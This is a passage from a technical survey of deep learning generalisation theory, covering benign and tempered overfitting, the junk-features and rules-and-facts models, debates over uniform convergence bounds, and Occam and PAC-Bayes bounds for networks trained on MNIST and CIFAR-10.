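One can also compute this solution without SGD, by solving n equations that contain only dot products between inputs. Replacing the dot product with a kernel, which is another measure of similarity, amounts to giving the linear model many more features. Zhang and colleagues solved the equations for MNIST with a kernel in less than three minutes on a workstation, although the table of similarities took up 30 gigabytes. The solution fitted all the training labels and got 1.2% of the test digits wrong, and adding a regulariser did not improve it.

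On CIFAR-10, the same method had a test error of 46% with a standard kernel on the raw pixels, and 17% when the images first passed through 32,000 random convolutional filters. A regulariser lowered the 17% error to 15%.

A small norm alone can't explain these results. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed the MNIST images with wavelets, which respond to edges and textures, the test error halved to 0.6%, but the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390. This shows that we can't use the norm to choose features. It isn't evidence that a large norm is good, because norms computed from different features aren't really on the same scale. MNIST also has few wrong labels, so we can learn little from the experiment about the effect of fitting noise.

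### Junk features

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, analyse a model in which one can track the effect of the noise exactly. Each input has a few signal coordinates x_S, with variance 1, and a very large number, d_J, of junk coordinates x_J, which are unrelated to the label and each have the tiny variance λ/d_J. The label is a linear function of the signal plus random noise of variance σ².

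The junk part of each input has a squared length of about λ, and the junk parts of different inputs are nearly at right angles. Suppose the signal weights w_S leave an error of rᵢ = yᵢ − w_S·x_S,ᵢ on training example i. To fit the label exactly, the junk weights have to supply rᵢ. The shortest junk weights that do so for every example add up (rᵢ/λ) times each example's junk part, and their squared length is Σrᵢ²/λ. The squared length of all the weights together is then

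‖w_S‖² + (1/λ) · Σ (yᵢ − w_S·x_S,ᵢ)².

The exact fit with the smallest norm minimises this sum, and so does ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a penalty of λ times the squared norm of the weights. The exact fit therefore has the same signal weights as a ridge regression that uses only the signal, although nobody added a regulariser.

Suppose there is one signal coordinate with a true weight of 1, and let n = 100, σ² = 1, λ = 10 and d_J = 100,000. The fitted signal weight is about 100/(100 + 10) = 0.91. On the training examples, the junk weights add corrections with a variance of about 1, which account for all of the noise. On a new example, they add a random error with a variance of about nσ²/d_J = 0.001, because the example's junk part is nearly at right angles to those of the training examples. The expected squared error is about 1.02, and no predictor can get below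 1.

The smallest-norm solution puts the common pattern into the signal weight because this adds less to the squared length. A signal weight of 1 adds 1, however many examples there are, while reproducing the same pattern through the junk would add about n/λ, or 10. If λ were 10,000 instead, using the junk would add less than using a signal weight of 1. The signal weight would then be about 0.01, and the model would fit its training set perfectly but predict almost nothing about new examples.

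Zhou and colleagues prove that the expected error approaches the best possible if λ grows more slowly than n, with the number of junk coordinates taken to infinity first. The best choice is λ proportional to √n. The squared length of the weights is about σ²n/λ, so it grows like √n with this choice, even as the predictions improve. In the example it is about 11, and would be about 101 for n = 10,000 and λ = 100. This growth is one reason Zhou and colleagues used the model to test what uniform convergence can prove.

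### When overfitting is benign

Bartlett and colleagues found the general condition for linear regression. Let v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, scaled so that v₁ = 1. For the directions after the first k, define two effective ranks:

r_k = (v_{k+1} + v_{k+2} + …) / v_{k+1}

R_k = (v_{k+1} + v_{k+2} + …)² / (v_{k+1}² + v_{k+2}² + …).

If all the remaining variances are equal, both ranks are simply the number of remaining directions. If a few variances dominate, the ranks are much smaller. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. The first k* directions are the ones the data can determine, and the rest absorb noise. Fitting the noise then raises the expected squared error by an amount of order

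σ² · (k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

Bartlett and colleagues prove this as both an upper and a lower bound, up to constants. They call the inputs' covariance benign if, as n grows,

r₀/n → 0, k*/n → 0 and n/R_{k*} → 0.

In words, the total variance must be small compared with n, so that choosing the smallest-norm solution doesn't shrink the true weights too much. There must be far fewer than n important directions and far more than n unimportant ones, and the unimportant ones must have similar enough variances that the noise spreads thinly over them. In the junk-features model with one signal coordinate, r₀ is 1 + λ, k* is 1 and R_{k*} is d_J. With the numbers above, k*/n is 0.01 and n/R_{k*} is 0.001.

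The condition is hard to meet with a fixed covariance in infinitely many dimensions. For example, the variances v_k = 1/k² are not benign, because they fall too fast for the noise to be spread over enough directions. The variance left after the first k directions is about 1/k, so r_k is about k. This makes k* grow in proportion to n, so the ratio k*/n does not shrink.

The variances 1/(k·ln²(k + 1)), up to scaling, are benign. Here r_k is about k·ln k, so k* is of order n/ln n, and both noise terms shrink like 1/ln n. This is extremely slow, since going from 50,000 examples to a million lowers 1/ln n only from 0.092 to 0.072. Bartlett and colleagues show that variances with any power of k other than the first are not benign, whatever the power of the logarithm.

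Benign covariances are much more common if the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than n. Even if the variances fall exponentially, adding a little independent noise to every input coordinate makes the covariance benign, provided the noise's total variance is small compared with n but not exponentially small. Bartlett and colleagues consider this the typical case.

They also warn that their theorem doesn't directly cover neural networks, even very wide ones that behave almost like linear models. The theorem assumes that the inputs are a linear transformation of independent components, and the features of a wide network are not. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the theory to other norms and reports that Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs can lead to very different outcomes, even in well-studied cases.

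### Rules and facts

In earlier work, memorised noise is at best harmless. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, treat it as something the learner should remember. A language model, for example, has to learn the rules of grammar but also store the name of the capital of France. Feldman argued that memorising rare examples helps with similar new ones. In the rules-and-facts model, a memorised label doesn't help with any other input, but the learner still has to recall it.

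The inputs are Gaussian vectors in d dimensions. With probability 1 − ε, an input x gets the label sign(w*·x), where w* is the same for all examples. Otherwise it gets a random label of ±1, and the learner doesn't know which labels are random. Farné and colleagues measure how often the learner's prediction differs from sign(w*·x) on new inputs and what share of the random training labels it gets wrong.

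A linear classifier can't do well on both counts. If it learned w* perfectly, it would get half of the random labels wrong. Kernel methods can do better. In high dimensions, different inputs are nearly at right angles, and the table of similarities between n training inputs is approximately

μ₁² · (dot products divided by d) + μ⋆² · (1 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere),

apart from a constant that doesn't affect the result. The number μ₁² is the strength of the kernel's linear part, which learns the rule. The nonlinear parts together contribute μ⋆², which matters only when the kernel compares an input with itself, so it can store individual labels. It acts as a built-in ridge penalty, like the junk features.

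For the squared loss, an exact fit learns the rule best when

μ⋆²/μ₁² = π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1,

which is 0.94 if 10% of the labels are random and 5.3 if half of them are. At this ratio, no amount of regularisation would improve predictions on new inputs. With 10% random labels and about 2.2 examples per dimension, the kernel recalls every fact and breaks the rule on 20.8% of new inputs. The best possible learner that knows how the data arose, but not w*, would break it on 20.1%.

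Other ratios force a compromise. If μ⋆² is too small, a ridge penalty can bring the error on new inputs back to 20.8%, but the model then gets some of the facts wrong. If μ⋆² is too large, the model reproduces all the facts but learns the rule less well, and no penalty can fix this.

For a fixed share of random labels, even the best kernel's error on new inputs falls only like 1/√(n/d), while the best possible error falls like 1/(n/d). With 100 times as much data, the kernel's error falls by a factor of 10 and the best possible error by a factor of 100. Farné and colleagues leave open whether a neural network can reach the faster rate and still remember the facts.

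Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, follow the same model during training. If the nonlinear part of the kernel is too weak, test error reaches a minimum and then rises, so early stopping helps. If it is too strong, test error falls throughout training but ends higher than it would with a weaker nonlinear part. At the boundary between these two cases, the exact fit at the end of training has a lower test error than any of these kernels reaches earlier in training.

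### Learning first and overfitting later

A kernel method uses fixed features, whereas a network learns its own. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, study a network with m hidden units and the output

(1/m) · (a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + a_mσ(w_m·x)),

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function and the vectors wᵢ have length 1. The labels depend on a single direction in the input space, plus noise. Gradient descent with tiny steps adjusts both layers, and the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of weights.

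If the output weights aᵢ start at a moderate size, training goes through three stages. Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, suitably scaled.

- While t is of order 1, the hidden units turn towards the relevant direction. Training and test error fall together.
- When t is well above 1 but well below m, training error falls slowly and test error hardly changes.
- Once t reaches the order of m, the network fits the noise. Training error goes to zero, and test error rises.

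The delay comes from the output weights. The network can learn the relevant direction with output weights of ordinary size, but Bartlett's 1990s work on weight size implies that it cannot fit noise until their average size is of order √m. When the network trains on pure noise, the output weights grow roughly like t/√m for much of the time, so they take a time of order m to reach that size.

In the last stage the hidden units also turn away from the relevant direction, which Montanari and Urbani call feature unlearning. Test error ends up matching that of a kernel method whose features don't depend on the data. If the output weights start at order √m, the network largely skips the useful first stage.

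At a fixed ratio of examples to weights, larger networks therefore start to overfit later. This may help explain why networks in Arpit and colleagues' experiments learned what the true labels had in common before they fitted the false ones. But this isn't benign overfitting, because the networks perform worse once they fit the training data exactly than they did earlier in training.

Most of these results come from a calculation that replaces the network's errors with Gaussian random functions. Its predictions closely matched real two-layer networks trained with SGD. Montanari and Urbani also prove, for the original network, that the gap between test and training error is at most of order (1 + t)²/√m. This bound guarantees a small gap only while t is well below m^(1/4). For 10,000 hidden units, m^(1/4) is 10, while the calculation predicts that overfitting starts at a time of order 10,000.

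### Wrong labels in deep networks

When Zhang and colleagues randomised more of the training labels in 2016, test error rose steadily, but part of this increase must come from having fewer correct labels. Comparing a fully trained network with the same network stopped early can show how much harm fitting the noise does.

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, trained networks to tell apart two of the ten digits in images of house numbers. Networks that stopped training early approached zero test error as the training set grew, even with many flipped labels, but networks trained to fit the labels exactly did not. Fully trained networks also failed to approach zero test error when classifying CIFAR-10 images as animals or vehicles. In the classification experiments, each extra percentage point of flipped labels eventually lowered accuracy on correctly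 labelled test images by about one point. Mallinar and colleagues call this tempered overfitting, which lies between benign overfitting and catastrophic overfitting, where a classifier does no better than guessing.

They also used approximations from statistical physics to calculate when kernel regression behaves this way. If the kernel's eigenvalues fall like i^(−α), with α above 1, the expected squared error of the exact fit approaches ασ². The variances 1/k², which are not benign, therefore lead to twice the best possible error. For very wide ReLU networks, α is (d + 1)/d, where d is the input dimension, so the excess error is σ²/d. At d = 10, fitting the noise adds 10% to the unavoidable error.

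High-dimensional inputs also help in networks that are not kernel methods. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves, for a simple data distribution, that overfitting in two-layer networks gradually changes from tempered to benign as the input dimension rises. But according to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), almost all the work on benign overfitting in neural networks requires many more input dimensions than examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images but only 3,072 numbers per image, so such results don't apply to it. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, 2024) shows that overfitting is tempered in deep networks with binary weights, without this requirement.

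Recent experiments suggest that noise may do less harm in deeper networks. Farné and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with 1,228 randomly labelled cars among the 6,144 training images. They froze each network's features and refitted its last layer with different amounts of regularisation. With random features, the last layer that did best on new cats and dogs failed to reproduce many of the cars' labels, but with the features of a trained four-layer network, the best last layer reproduced all of them.

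Boncoraglio and Zdeborová used a similar training set of 7,000 images and followed the networks through training. Small or shallow networks eventually got worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorised the cars' random labels. Larger and deeper convolutional networks did best after they had memorised all of these labels, and early stopping gave no visible benefit. The pattern was the same when the cats and dogs had the random labels instead of the cars. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore hypothesise that large, deep image classifiers with competitive accuracy gain nothing from early stopping, even when many labels are random.

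This is compatible with wrong labels doing lasting harm, since a network can perform best at the end of training and still have a higher error than the best possible. It is harder to reconcile with the house-number experiment, in which early stopping clearly helped large networks. The two experiments used different images, amounts of noise and training set sizes, and neither paper shows which difference matters. In the kernel theory, also, the best result comes at the end of training only for one particular balance between the kernel's linear and nonlinear parts. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová don't know how training would lead a deep network to a similar balance.

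## Replies in defence of uniform convergence, 2019 to 2026

Nagarajan and Kolter's argument depends on a transformed copy of the training set, which the classifier gets completely wrong but a two-sided bound has to cover. Theorists who wanted to keep uniform convergence tried to exclude that copy. Some compared the classifier with a similar one that stores less about its training examples, and others considered only functions that fit the actual training set. Researchers also asked whether one-sided bounds, which limit only how far test error can exceed training error, would do better, and some of the answers were negative.

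### A surrogate that forgets the noise

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, introduce a surrogate, which is a second predictor Q that resembles the learned predictor h but depends less on the details of the training set. Nobody has to use Q, because it appears only in the proof. Adding and subtracting its errors splits the generalisation gap into three terms:

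gap of h = (test error of h − test error of Q) + (gap of Q) + (training error of Q − training error of h).

Uniform convergence only has to bound the middle term, over the set of possible surrogates. The other two terms need arguments of their own.

The first test case is a version of the made-up learner that errs only at the opposites of its training inputs. Each input is a string of 40 random bits, and the label records whether at most 20 of them are 1s. The learner returns the correct rule, except that it mislabels any string made by flipping every bit of a training input, unless that string is also in the training set. With n = 1,000, it errs on at most 1,000 of the 2⁴⁰ possible strings, so its test error is below one in a billion. But it almost certainly gets the whole flipped dataset wrong, so any two-sided bound for it is again practically 1.

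To build the surrogate, Negrea and colleagues erase the first k bits of every training input. For each new prediction, they fill in those bits at random, relabel the strings and apply the original learner. The refilled training set has the same distribution as the real one, so the expected test error doesn't change and the first term is zero. The surrogate errs on a flipped training input if the k random bits match the erased ones, which happens with probability 2^(−k). There is also a tiny chance that another training input causes the error. Erasing 20 bits lowers the error on the flipped dataset from about 1 to about one in a million.

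With 20 bits erased, their theorem limits the expected gap of the original learner to 0.7 percentage points. With 10 bits erased, the limit is 890 percentage points, although the surrogate already gets only about 0.1% of the flipped inputs wrong. Negrea and colleagues suspect that a better proof would require erasing fewer bits. The example shows that the method works, but not that it is needed, since the test error was obvious from the definition of the learner.

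Their second case is linear regression with noisy labels, where the learner returns the smallest weights that fit the data exactly. The surrogate is the smallest-norm fit to the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. If the noise has variance σ², the surrogate's average squared error on the training labels is about σ², so the third term tends to σ². Uniform convergence shows that the middle term shrinks like 1/√n, provided the covariance of the inputs is benign and the signal stays bounded. The first term is the extra error on new examples caused by fitting the noise, and for this Negrea and colleagues use the analysis of benign overfitting by Bartlett, Long and colleagues.

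In this case, uniform convergence explains why the model learns the signal, but not the more puzzling fact that the stored noise does so little damage. An earlier version of the paper claimed a good bound under slightly weaker conditions. Alexander Tsigler found an error in that version, and the corrected theorem assumes the same benign covariance as the original analysis.

The method is uninformative if the surrogate is badly chosen. If Q retains no information about the training set, its own gap is zero on average, and the whole gap of h moves to the third term. The whole gap stays in the middle term if Q retains all of that information. A useful surrogate would retain only some of it, and the paper does not offer one for a deep network. Nagarajan and Kolter's suggestion of separating the real pattern from the accidental part has the same problem.

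### Norm balls and reversed junk

Zhou and colleagues asked whether uniform convergence could prove that the smallest-norm exact fit is consistent in their junk-features model. In this model, a few signal coordinates determine the label apart from noise, and a huge number of junk coordinates absorb that noise. The fit is consistent, meaning that its expected squared error approaches σ², the lowest possible, as n grows.

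Bounding the gap between training and test loss for all weight vectors no longer than the learned one fails, because the largest such gap grows without limit while the learned vector's test loss approaches σ². The squared length of the learned vector grows like σ²n/λ, where λ is the total variance of the junk. In some direction, the variance of the training inputs differs from that of the distribution by about √(λ/n). A weight vector of the permitted length that points in this direction has a gap of roughly the product, σ²√(n/λ). If n goes from 100 to 10,000 and λ from 10 to 100, then √(n/λ) rises from 3.2 to 10.

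They then considered the tightest possible class, as Nagarajan and Kolter had done, which contains only the weight vectors that the algorithm returns on typical training sets. Reversing the junk in a training set gives an equally likely training set, so the class must include weights learned from reversed data.

The result is easiest to see when the labels are pure noise with variance σ². Suppose a training input x has label 2. In the reversed dataset, −x has that label instead. Weights that fit the reversed data predict 2 at −x, and because the model is linear, they predict −2 at x. The squared error on the original example is (−2 − 2)² = 16, four times the squared label. Averaged over the training set, this gives 4σ².

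The junk weights have almost no effect on new data, so the same weights predict almost 0 there and their test loss is σ². This differs from their training loss by 3σ², so no two-sided bound can be smaller than 3σ². The bound would have to fall to σ² to prove consistency for a model with zero training loss.

Adding signal coordinates doesn't help, because a few of them can fit only a negligible part of the noise when there are many labels. The theorem also covers many algorithms besides the smallest-norm one. It even applies to the exact fit closest to the true weights, which nobody could compute without knowing those weights.

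### What the argument cannot say about one-sided bounds

The weights learned from reversed data have a high loss on the original dataset but a low loss on new data, so the gap between the two losses is harmless. Bartlett and Long (2020) raise the same objection in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*. They argue that Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found a case in which uniform convergence could not prove that an algorithm predicts poorly, whereas the interesting question is what can prove that it predicts well.

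Zhou and colleagues show that the 2019 approach can never rule out one-sided bounds. Suppose an algorithm's test error is at most ε on all but a fraction δ of training sets. Discard that fraction, and let the class contain the functions learned from the rest. Every function in the class has a test error of at most ε. Training error can't be negative, so

test error − training error ≤ ε

for every function in the class and every dataset, including the reversed ones. A good one-sided bound therefore exists whenever the algorithm generalises. In the linear classifier with n = 100, it would be around 0.004%.

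But this derivation cannot explain the low test error, because its first step assumes it. To explain it, a bound would have to define the class in another way, for example by the norm of the weights, and then prove that no member of the class has both a low training error and a high test error. Existing proof techniques bound the gap in both directions, so the 2019 argument describes a real limit of those techniques, but not of one-sided uniform convergence in general.

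### Considering only functions that fit the data

The learned model has zero training loss, so one can restrict the class to weight vectors that also have zero loss on the same training set. This excludes the weights learned from data with the junk features reversed, whose loss on the original data is 4σ². It also makes two-sided and one-sided bounds equivalent, since the gap between test and training loss is now equal to the test loss.

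Zhou and colleagues argue that this is still uniform convergence, and one of its oldest forms, even though the class now depends on the training set. Leslie Valiant used it in 1984 in his founding paper on learnability, and it is behind the sharper classical bound for functions that make no training mistakes. Its use with noisy labels, where an exact fit has to reproduce the noise, was new.

In the junk-features model, uniform convergence over low-norm exact fits does prove consistency. Among all exact fits whose norm is at most α times the smallest possible, the worst expected test loss approaches α²σ². For α = 1 this is σ², so the minimum-norm fit is consistent. An exact fit with a norm 10% above the minimum has an expected test loss of at most 1.21σ² in the limit, which is useful because training rarely finds the exact minimum.

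The reason is that if an exact fit has the wrong signal weight, its junk weights have to cancel the error on every training example, which increases its norm. In the earlier example with one signal coordinate, n = 100, λ = 10 and σ² = 1, the smallest exact fit has a signal weight of about 0.91 and a squared length of about 10.8. Changing that signal weight by a adds about a²(1 + n/λ), or 11a², to the squared length. If the norm can be at most 10% above the minimum, the squared length can grow by only about 2.3, so a can be at most about 0.45. The signal weight can then fall to 0.46, which raises the test loss from about 1.02 to 1.3. The full norm ball also contains predictors that don't fit the training data exactly, and their junk weights don't have to cancel errors in the signal weight.

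General theorems of this kind already existed but were far too loose. Zhou and colleagues cite one with a factor of 200,000·log³(n), which is about 20 million at n = 100. To prove consistency, the factor has to approach 1. In a 2019 talk, Mikhail Belkin said that there were no uniform bounds this tight for models that fit their data exactly, and "no reason they should exist".

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, proved such a bound for linear regression with any Gaussian inputs. It uses the Gaussian width W of a set of weight vectors. To calculate W, draw a random input, find the largest prediction (ignoring its sign) that any vector in the set makes for it, and average over inputs. Apart from factors and terms that become negligible under suitable conditions, every exact fit in the set satisfies

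test loss ≤ W²/n.

The proof uses a theorem that Yehoram Gordon published in 1985, which allows the table of random inputs to be replaced with two random vectors. Then a weight vector with test loss L can fit all n noisy labels only if it makes a prediction of size about √(nL) on a single random input. If no weight vector in the set can do that, none with a test loss as high as L fits the labels exactly.

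For all weight vectors of length at most B, the width is about B times the typical length of an input, and the bound becomes

test loss ≤ B² · (average squared length of an input) / n.

In the example above this is 10.8 · 11/100, or 1.19, compared with an actual loss of 1.02. The squared length of the learned weights still grows with the training set, roughly like σ²n divided by the variance of the unimportant directions, but here the n cancels and leaves σ², so the growth does no harm. From this, Koehler and colleagues recover the benign overfitting conditions of Bartlett, Long and colleagues, and slightly improve them for inputs with a few very large variances.

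They also apply the theorem to exact fits with the smallest sum of absolute weights, and prove for the first time that this method can be consistent when the labels are noisy and the inputs are Gaussian. But the number of coordinates has to grow faster than exponentially in n, so the result mainly shows that the theorem is general.

The result shows that uniform convergence can explain benign overfitting in at least one setting, although other methods had already explained it there. The constants in the proof are also large, so the guarantee for a single signal coordinate starts only at around 20,000 examples. Koehler and colleagues expect a similar bound for non-Gaussian inputs but leave this open, along with the cases of small non-zero training loss and deep networks. Even for very wide networks, the known guarantees have trouble with noise. Bartlett and Long point out that the bound of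 Arora and colleagues becomes vacuous when the labels contain independent noise.

### A network with random features

Yang, Bai and Mei (2021), in *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models*, studied a model closer to a neural network. It has one hidden layer with fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output weights. The labels are a linear function of the inputs, with or without noise. The numbers of examples, hidden units and input coordinates grow in proportion to one another.

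They calculated the ordinary uniform convergence bound over a norm ball, the bound over only the exact fits in that ball, and the true test loss of the smallest-norm fit. The ball's squared radius was a fixed multiple, such as 1.5, of the smallest-norm fit's squared norm. The table shows how each quantity changes with 100 times more data per input coordinate, when there are many hidden units and already plenty of data. For noisy labels, the table gives the change in the excess over the best possible loss.

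| Quantity | Noisy labels | No noise |
|---|---|---|
| Bound over the norm ball | 10 times larger | 10 times smaller |
| Bound over exact fits in the ball | about the same | 100 times smaller |
| True loss | 100 times smaller | 10,000 times smaller |

When the labels are noisy, the squared norm needed to fit them grows in proportion to the number of examples, and the ordinary bound grows with it. Restricting the class to predictors that fit the data exactly stops this growth, but the bound still doesn't approach the true loss. Without noise, both bounds shrink, but more slowly than the true loss. So uniform convergence can give an informative bound that shrinks too slowly, which is a milder failure than the one in the 2019 examples.

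The noisy case is less conclusive than it looks. Allowing norms a fixed proportion above the minimum would also leave an excess loss in the junk-features model. Koehler and colleagues suggest that the difference might disappear in Yang and colleagues' model too if the allowance shrinks towards zero. Yang and colleagues obtained the rates by fitting lines to their exact formulas, which depend on assumptions about random matrices that they believe but did not prove. Both bounds still correctly predict that the test loss falls as the number of hidden units grows.

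### Bounds that know too little about the data

Bartlett and Long also proved a negative result that does not depend on two-sidedness. It applies to any bound on the excess test loss calculated only from the learned model, the number of examples n and the confidence level, whether or not the bound comes from uniform convergence. The bound must also hold for a broad family of distributions and not get much worse as data are added. For any such bound, there are simple distributions with Gaussian inputs on which the smallest-norm exact fit has an excess loss of order 1/√n, while the bound stays above a fixed constant at least half the time, for most values of n.

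The proof compares two situations that lead to the same learned models. In one, the inputs come from a continuous distribution and never repeat, so fitting the noise can be benign. In the other, only 10,000 inputs are possible, and the training set is about 1,000 draws from them. About 9% of the possible inputs then appear exactly once in training. When one of them comes up in a test, the model returns the noisy label it stored. The test label is noisy too, so the expected squared error is 2σ² instead of σ², which makes the overall excess loss at least 0.09σ².

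If we merge any repeated inputs in the second training set and average their labels, the result looks just like a training set of about 950 examples from the first situation, apart from a small adjustment to the label noise, and the learning algorithm returns the same models. A bound that depends only on the model and the number of examples therefore has to be large enough for the worse situation, even when it is applied to the other.

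This is compatible with the success of Koehler and colleagues, because their bound also uses the fact that the training error is zero. No function can fit an input that appears twice with different labels, so the training error is positive in the second situation, and knowing that it is zero rules that situation out. Their theorem also assumes Gaussian inputs, so it does not apply to inputs drawn from a list of 10,000. A good bound for models that fit noise therefore has to use some fact about the data that cannot be read from the trained weights.

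Glasgow and colleagues found a related problem with margins in classification. Besides their result on one-sided uniform convergence, they considered bounds of the form

test error ≤ G/γᵖ,

where γ is the smallest margin on the training set for weights of a fixed length, p is a whole number and G does not depend on the classifier. The standard norm bound for linear classifiers has this form with p = 1. If such a bound holds both for a distribution and for the one with the opposite signal, and there are enough dimensions per example, it stays above a constant for almost half of all training sets, even for the classifier with the largest possible margin.

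Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier roughly illustrates this. With n = 100, the good classifier has a margin of about 36 on its training set. A classifier trained for the opposite signal has weights of the same length and a margin of about 28 on the same data, but it gets nearly every new example wrong, so its bound must be close to 1. The bound for the good classifier can then be no smaller than about (28/36)^p, which is 0.78 when p = 1 and 0.60 when p = 2.

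Considering only classifiers that make no training mistakes wouldn't help here, because the bad classifier makes none. In regression the restriction is much stronger, since an exact fit has to match every label's value, not just its sign. A bound for this classification problem would have to apply only to classifiers with margins very close to the maximum, and a smooth power of the margin cannot separate 36 from 28 sharply enough.

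### How people judge the 2019 result now

Most of these replies treat Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem as limited to certain tools and settings. Bartlett and Long call it an important step because it allowed the class to depend on the distribution, but they say it excludes only two-sided bounds. Other commentators have been harsher. In April 2026, Lawrence Chan published several posts on the forum LessWrong about the decline of classical deep learning theory, by which Chan meant the attempt to use generalisation bounds to explain networks trained by SGD. The first, *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, is about the random-label experiments, and Chan admits its title exaggerates.

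One reader argued that learning theory already had an answer in 2016. Nonuniform learning, which was in a standard textbook by 2014, divides a large class into a sequence of smaller ones and gives each its own bound. A network trained on real labels could then belong to a simpler class than one trained on random labels, and theorists would only need to find the right measure of simplicity. This answers the 2016 objection, but if the bound for each smaller class is two-sided, Nagarajan and Kolter's argument still applies, and the proposal needs one of the ways around it described above.

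Dmitry Vaintrob, who works on theories of very wide networks, questioned why classical bounds should matter so much. Vaintrob considered VC dimension largely defunct for interesting data and said that newer theories have their own accounts of generalisation. Vaintrob compared the field to physics before the Second World War, which had useful partial tools but no complete theory. Chan replied that physicists then already knew what the sun was made of and how it produced energy, and that deep learning theory has nothing comparable. Chan still wanted more theoretical research, but did not expect the classical approach to succeed.

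Chan had also written a sceptical review of *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), which answers common arguments against the possibility of such a theory. In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, Chan partly withdrew the criticism after reading more about very wide networks, because experiments had confirmed predictions from that work. Chan still considered the results of 2016 and 2019 "genuinely damning" for uniform convergence and for older PAC-Bayes methods, and thought that the work on wide networks addressed different questions.

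That verdict is fair for the norm bounds of 2017, which were enormous and often grew with more data. It is too strong for uniform convergence as a whole, given what Koehler and colleagues proved for linear regression. But none of the replies gives Chan's critics a useful bound for an ordinary deep network trained on photographs.

Readers of the later post also disagreed about what should replace the classical approach. One thought that singular learning theory, which studies models where many weight settings compute the same function, had already explained why networks trained by SGD generalise. Others, including a defender of the theory, replied that it describes Bayesian learning rather than SGD, and that showing how large models can generalise doesn't explain why trained ones do.

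## Bounds that give usable numbers, 2017 to 2026

The replies to Nagarajan and Kolter dealt mostly with simpler models, but since 2017 other researchers have obtained bounds for deep networks that are clearly better than guessing. Most of these researchers change the network before bounding its error, either by compressing it or by adding random noise to its weights. The bound then depends on the number of bits needed to describe the changed network, and hardly at all on the number of weights in the original.

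### Paying by the bit

The union bound for a finite class gives every function an equal share of the failure probability δ, but the shares don't have to be equal. Suppose we choose a code before seeing any data that describes each network by a string of b bits, where b can vary between networks and no string is the beginning of another. The numbers 2^(−b) then add up to at most 1. (For the strings 0, 10 and 11, they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.) We can therefore give each network a share of δ·2^(−b), so networks with shorter descriptions get larger shares.

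For a single network fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that test error exceeds training error by ε or more to exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to the network's share and solving for ε gives

ε = √((b·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The shares add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the code has a test error at most its own ε above its training error. This is the Occam bound, named after the principle that one should prefer simple explanations.

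CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images. If we ignore δ, which adds almost nothing, the gap is at most about 0.24 for a network that fits into 1 kilobyte (8,000 bits) and about 0.74 for one that needs 10 kilobytes. Guessing among ten classes gives an error of 0.9, so the bound becomes vacuous at about 14.6 kilobytes even if the training error is zero. At 32 bits per weight, the small Inception network from the random-label experiments needs about 6,600 kilobytes, roughly 450 times as much as those 14.6 kilobytes.

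Anyone who has the images can recover the random labels from a network that has memorised them, so the network serves as a description of those labels. With ten classes and 50,000 images, such a description needs about 166,000 bits, which makes the Occam bound about 1.07. More data doesn't help, because the number of bits grows in proportion to the number of images n and the bound stays at √(ln 10 / 2). The Occam bound is therefore practically certain to be vacuous for a network that has memorised random labels, though it can be small for one trained on real labels.

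*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) uses a counting argument to show that random labels can almost never be compressed much. There are far fewer short strings than possible sets of labels, so the chance that a random set has a description c bits shorter than the plain list is at most 2^(1−c). For c = 21, that is about one in a million. A network that fits the labels is one such description, and if it makes mistakes, the corrections count towards its length. By contrast, the real CIFAR-10 labels take up 20.3 kilobytes as a plain list, but the best network and its corrections take up only 8.6.

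### Weights that need not be exact

A PAC-Bayes bound saves bits by leaving the weights partly unspecified. If we treat all values of a weight between −1 and 1 as equally likely before training, placing the weight within an interval of width 0.02 takes log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. Only 2 bits are needed if the network works equally well for any value in an interval of width 0.5.

In general, we fix a probability distribution P over the weights before seeing the data. After training we choose a second distribution, Q, and the classifier draws fresh weights from Q for every prediction. David McAllester proved the original bound in 1999. One simple version says that with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

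test error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))).

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(w)/P(w)) over weights w drawn from Q. If Q puts all its probability on a single network to which P gives probability 2^(−b), the divergence is b·ln 2, and the bound reduces to the Occam bound apart from a small term.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this to get the first useful numbers for networks with many more weights than examples. They trained perceptrons with SGD to tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9, using 55,000 MNIST images. P was Gaussian noise around the random starting weights, and Q was Gaussian noise around the trained weights, with a separate noise level for each weight. They then adjusted the centre of Q and all the noise levels by gradient descent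 to make the bound as small as possible.

| Quantity | One layer of 600 units, real labels | Two layers of 1,200 units, real labels | One layer of 600 units, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 471,000 | 2,384,000 | 472,000 |
| Test error after SGD | 1.8% | 1.5% | 50.8% |
| Test error of the noisy network | 3.4% | 3.5% | 50.3% |
| KL(Q‖P) | 5,144 | 8,558 | 201,131 |
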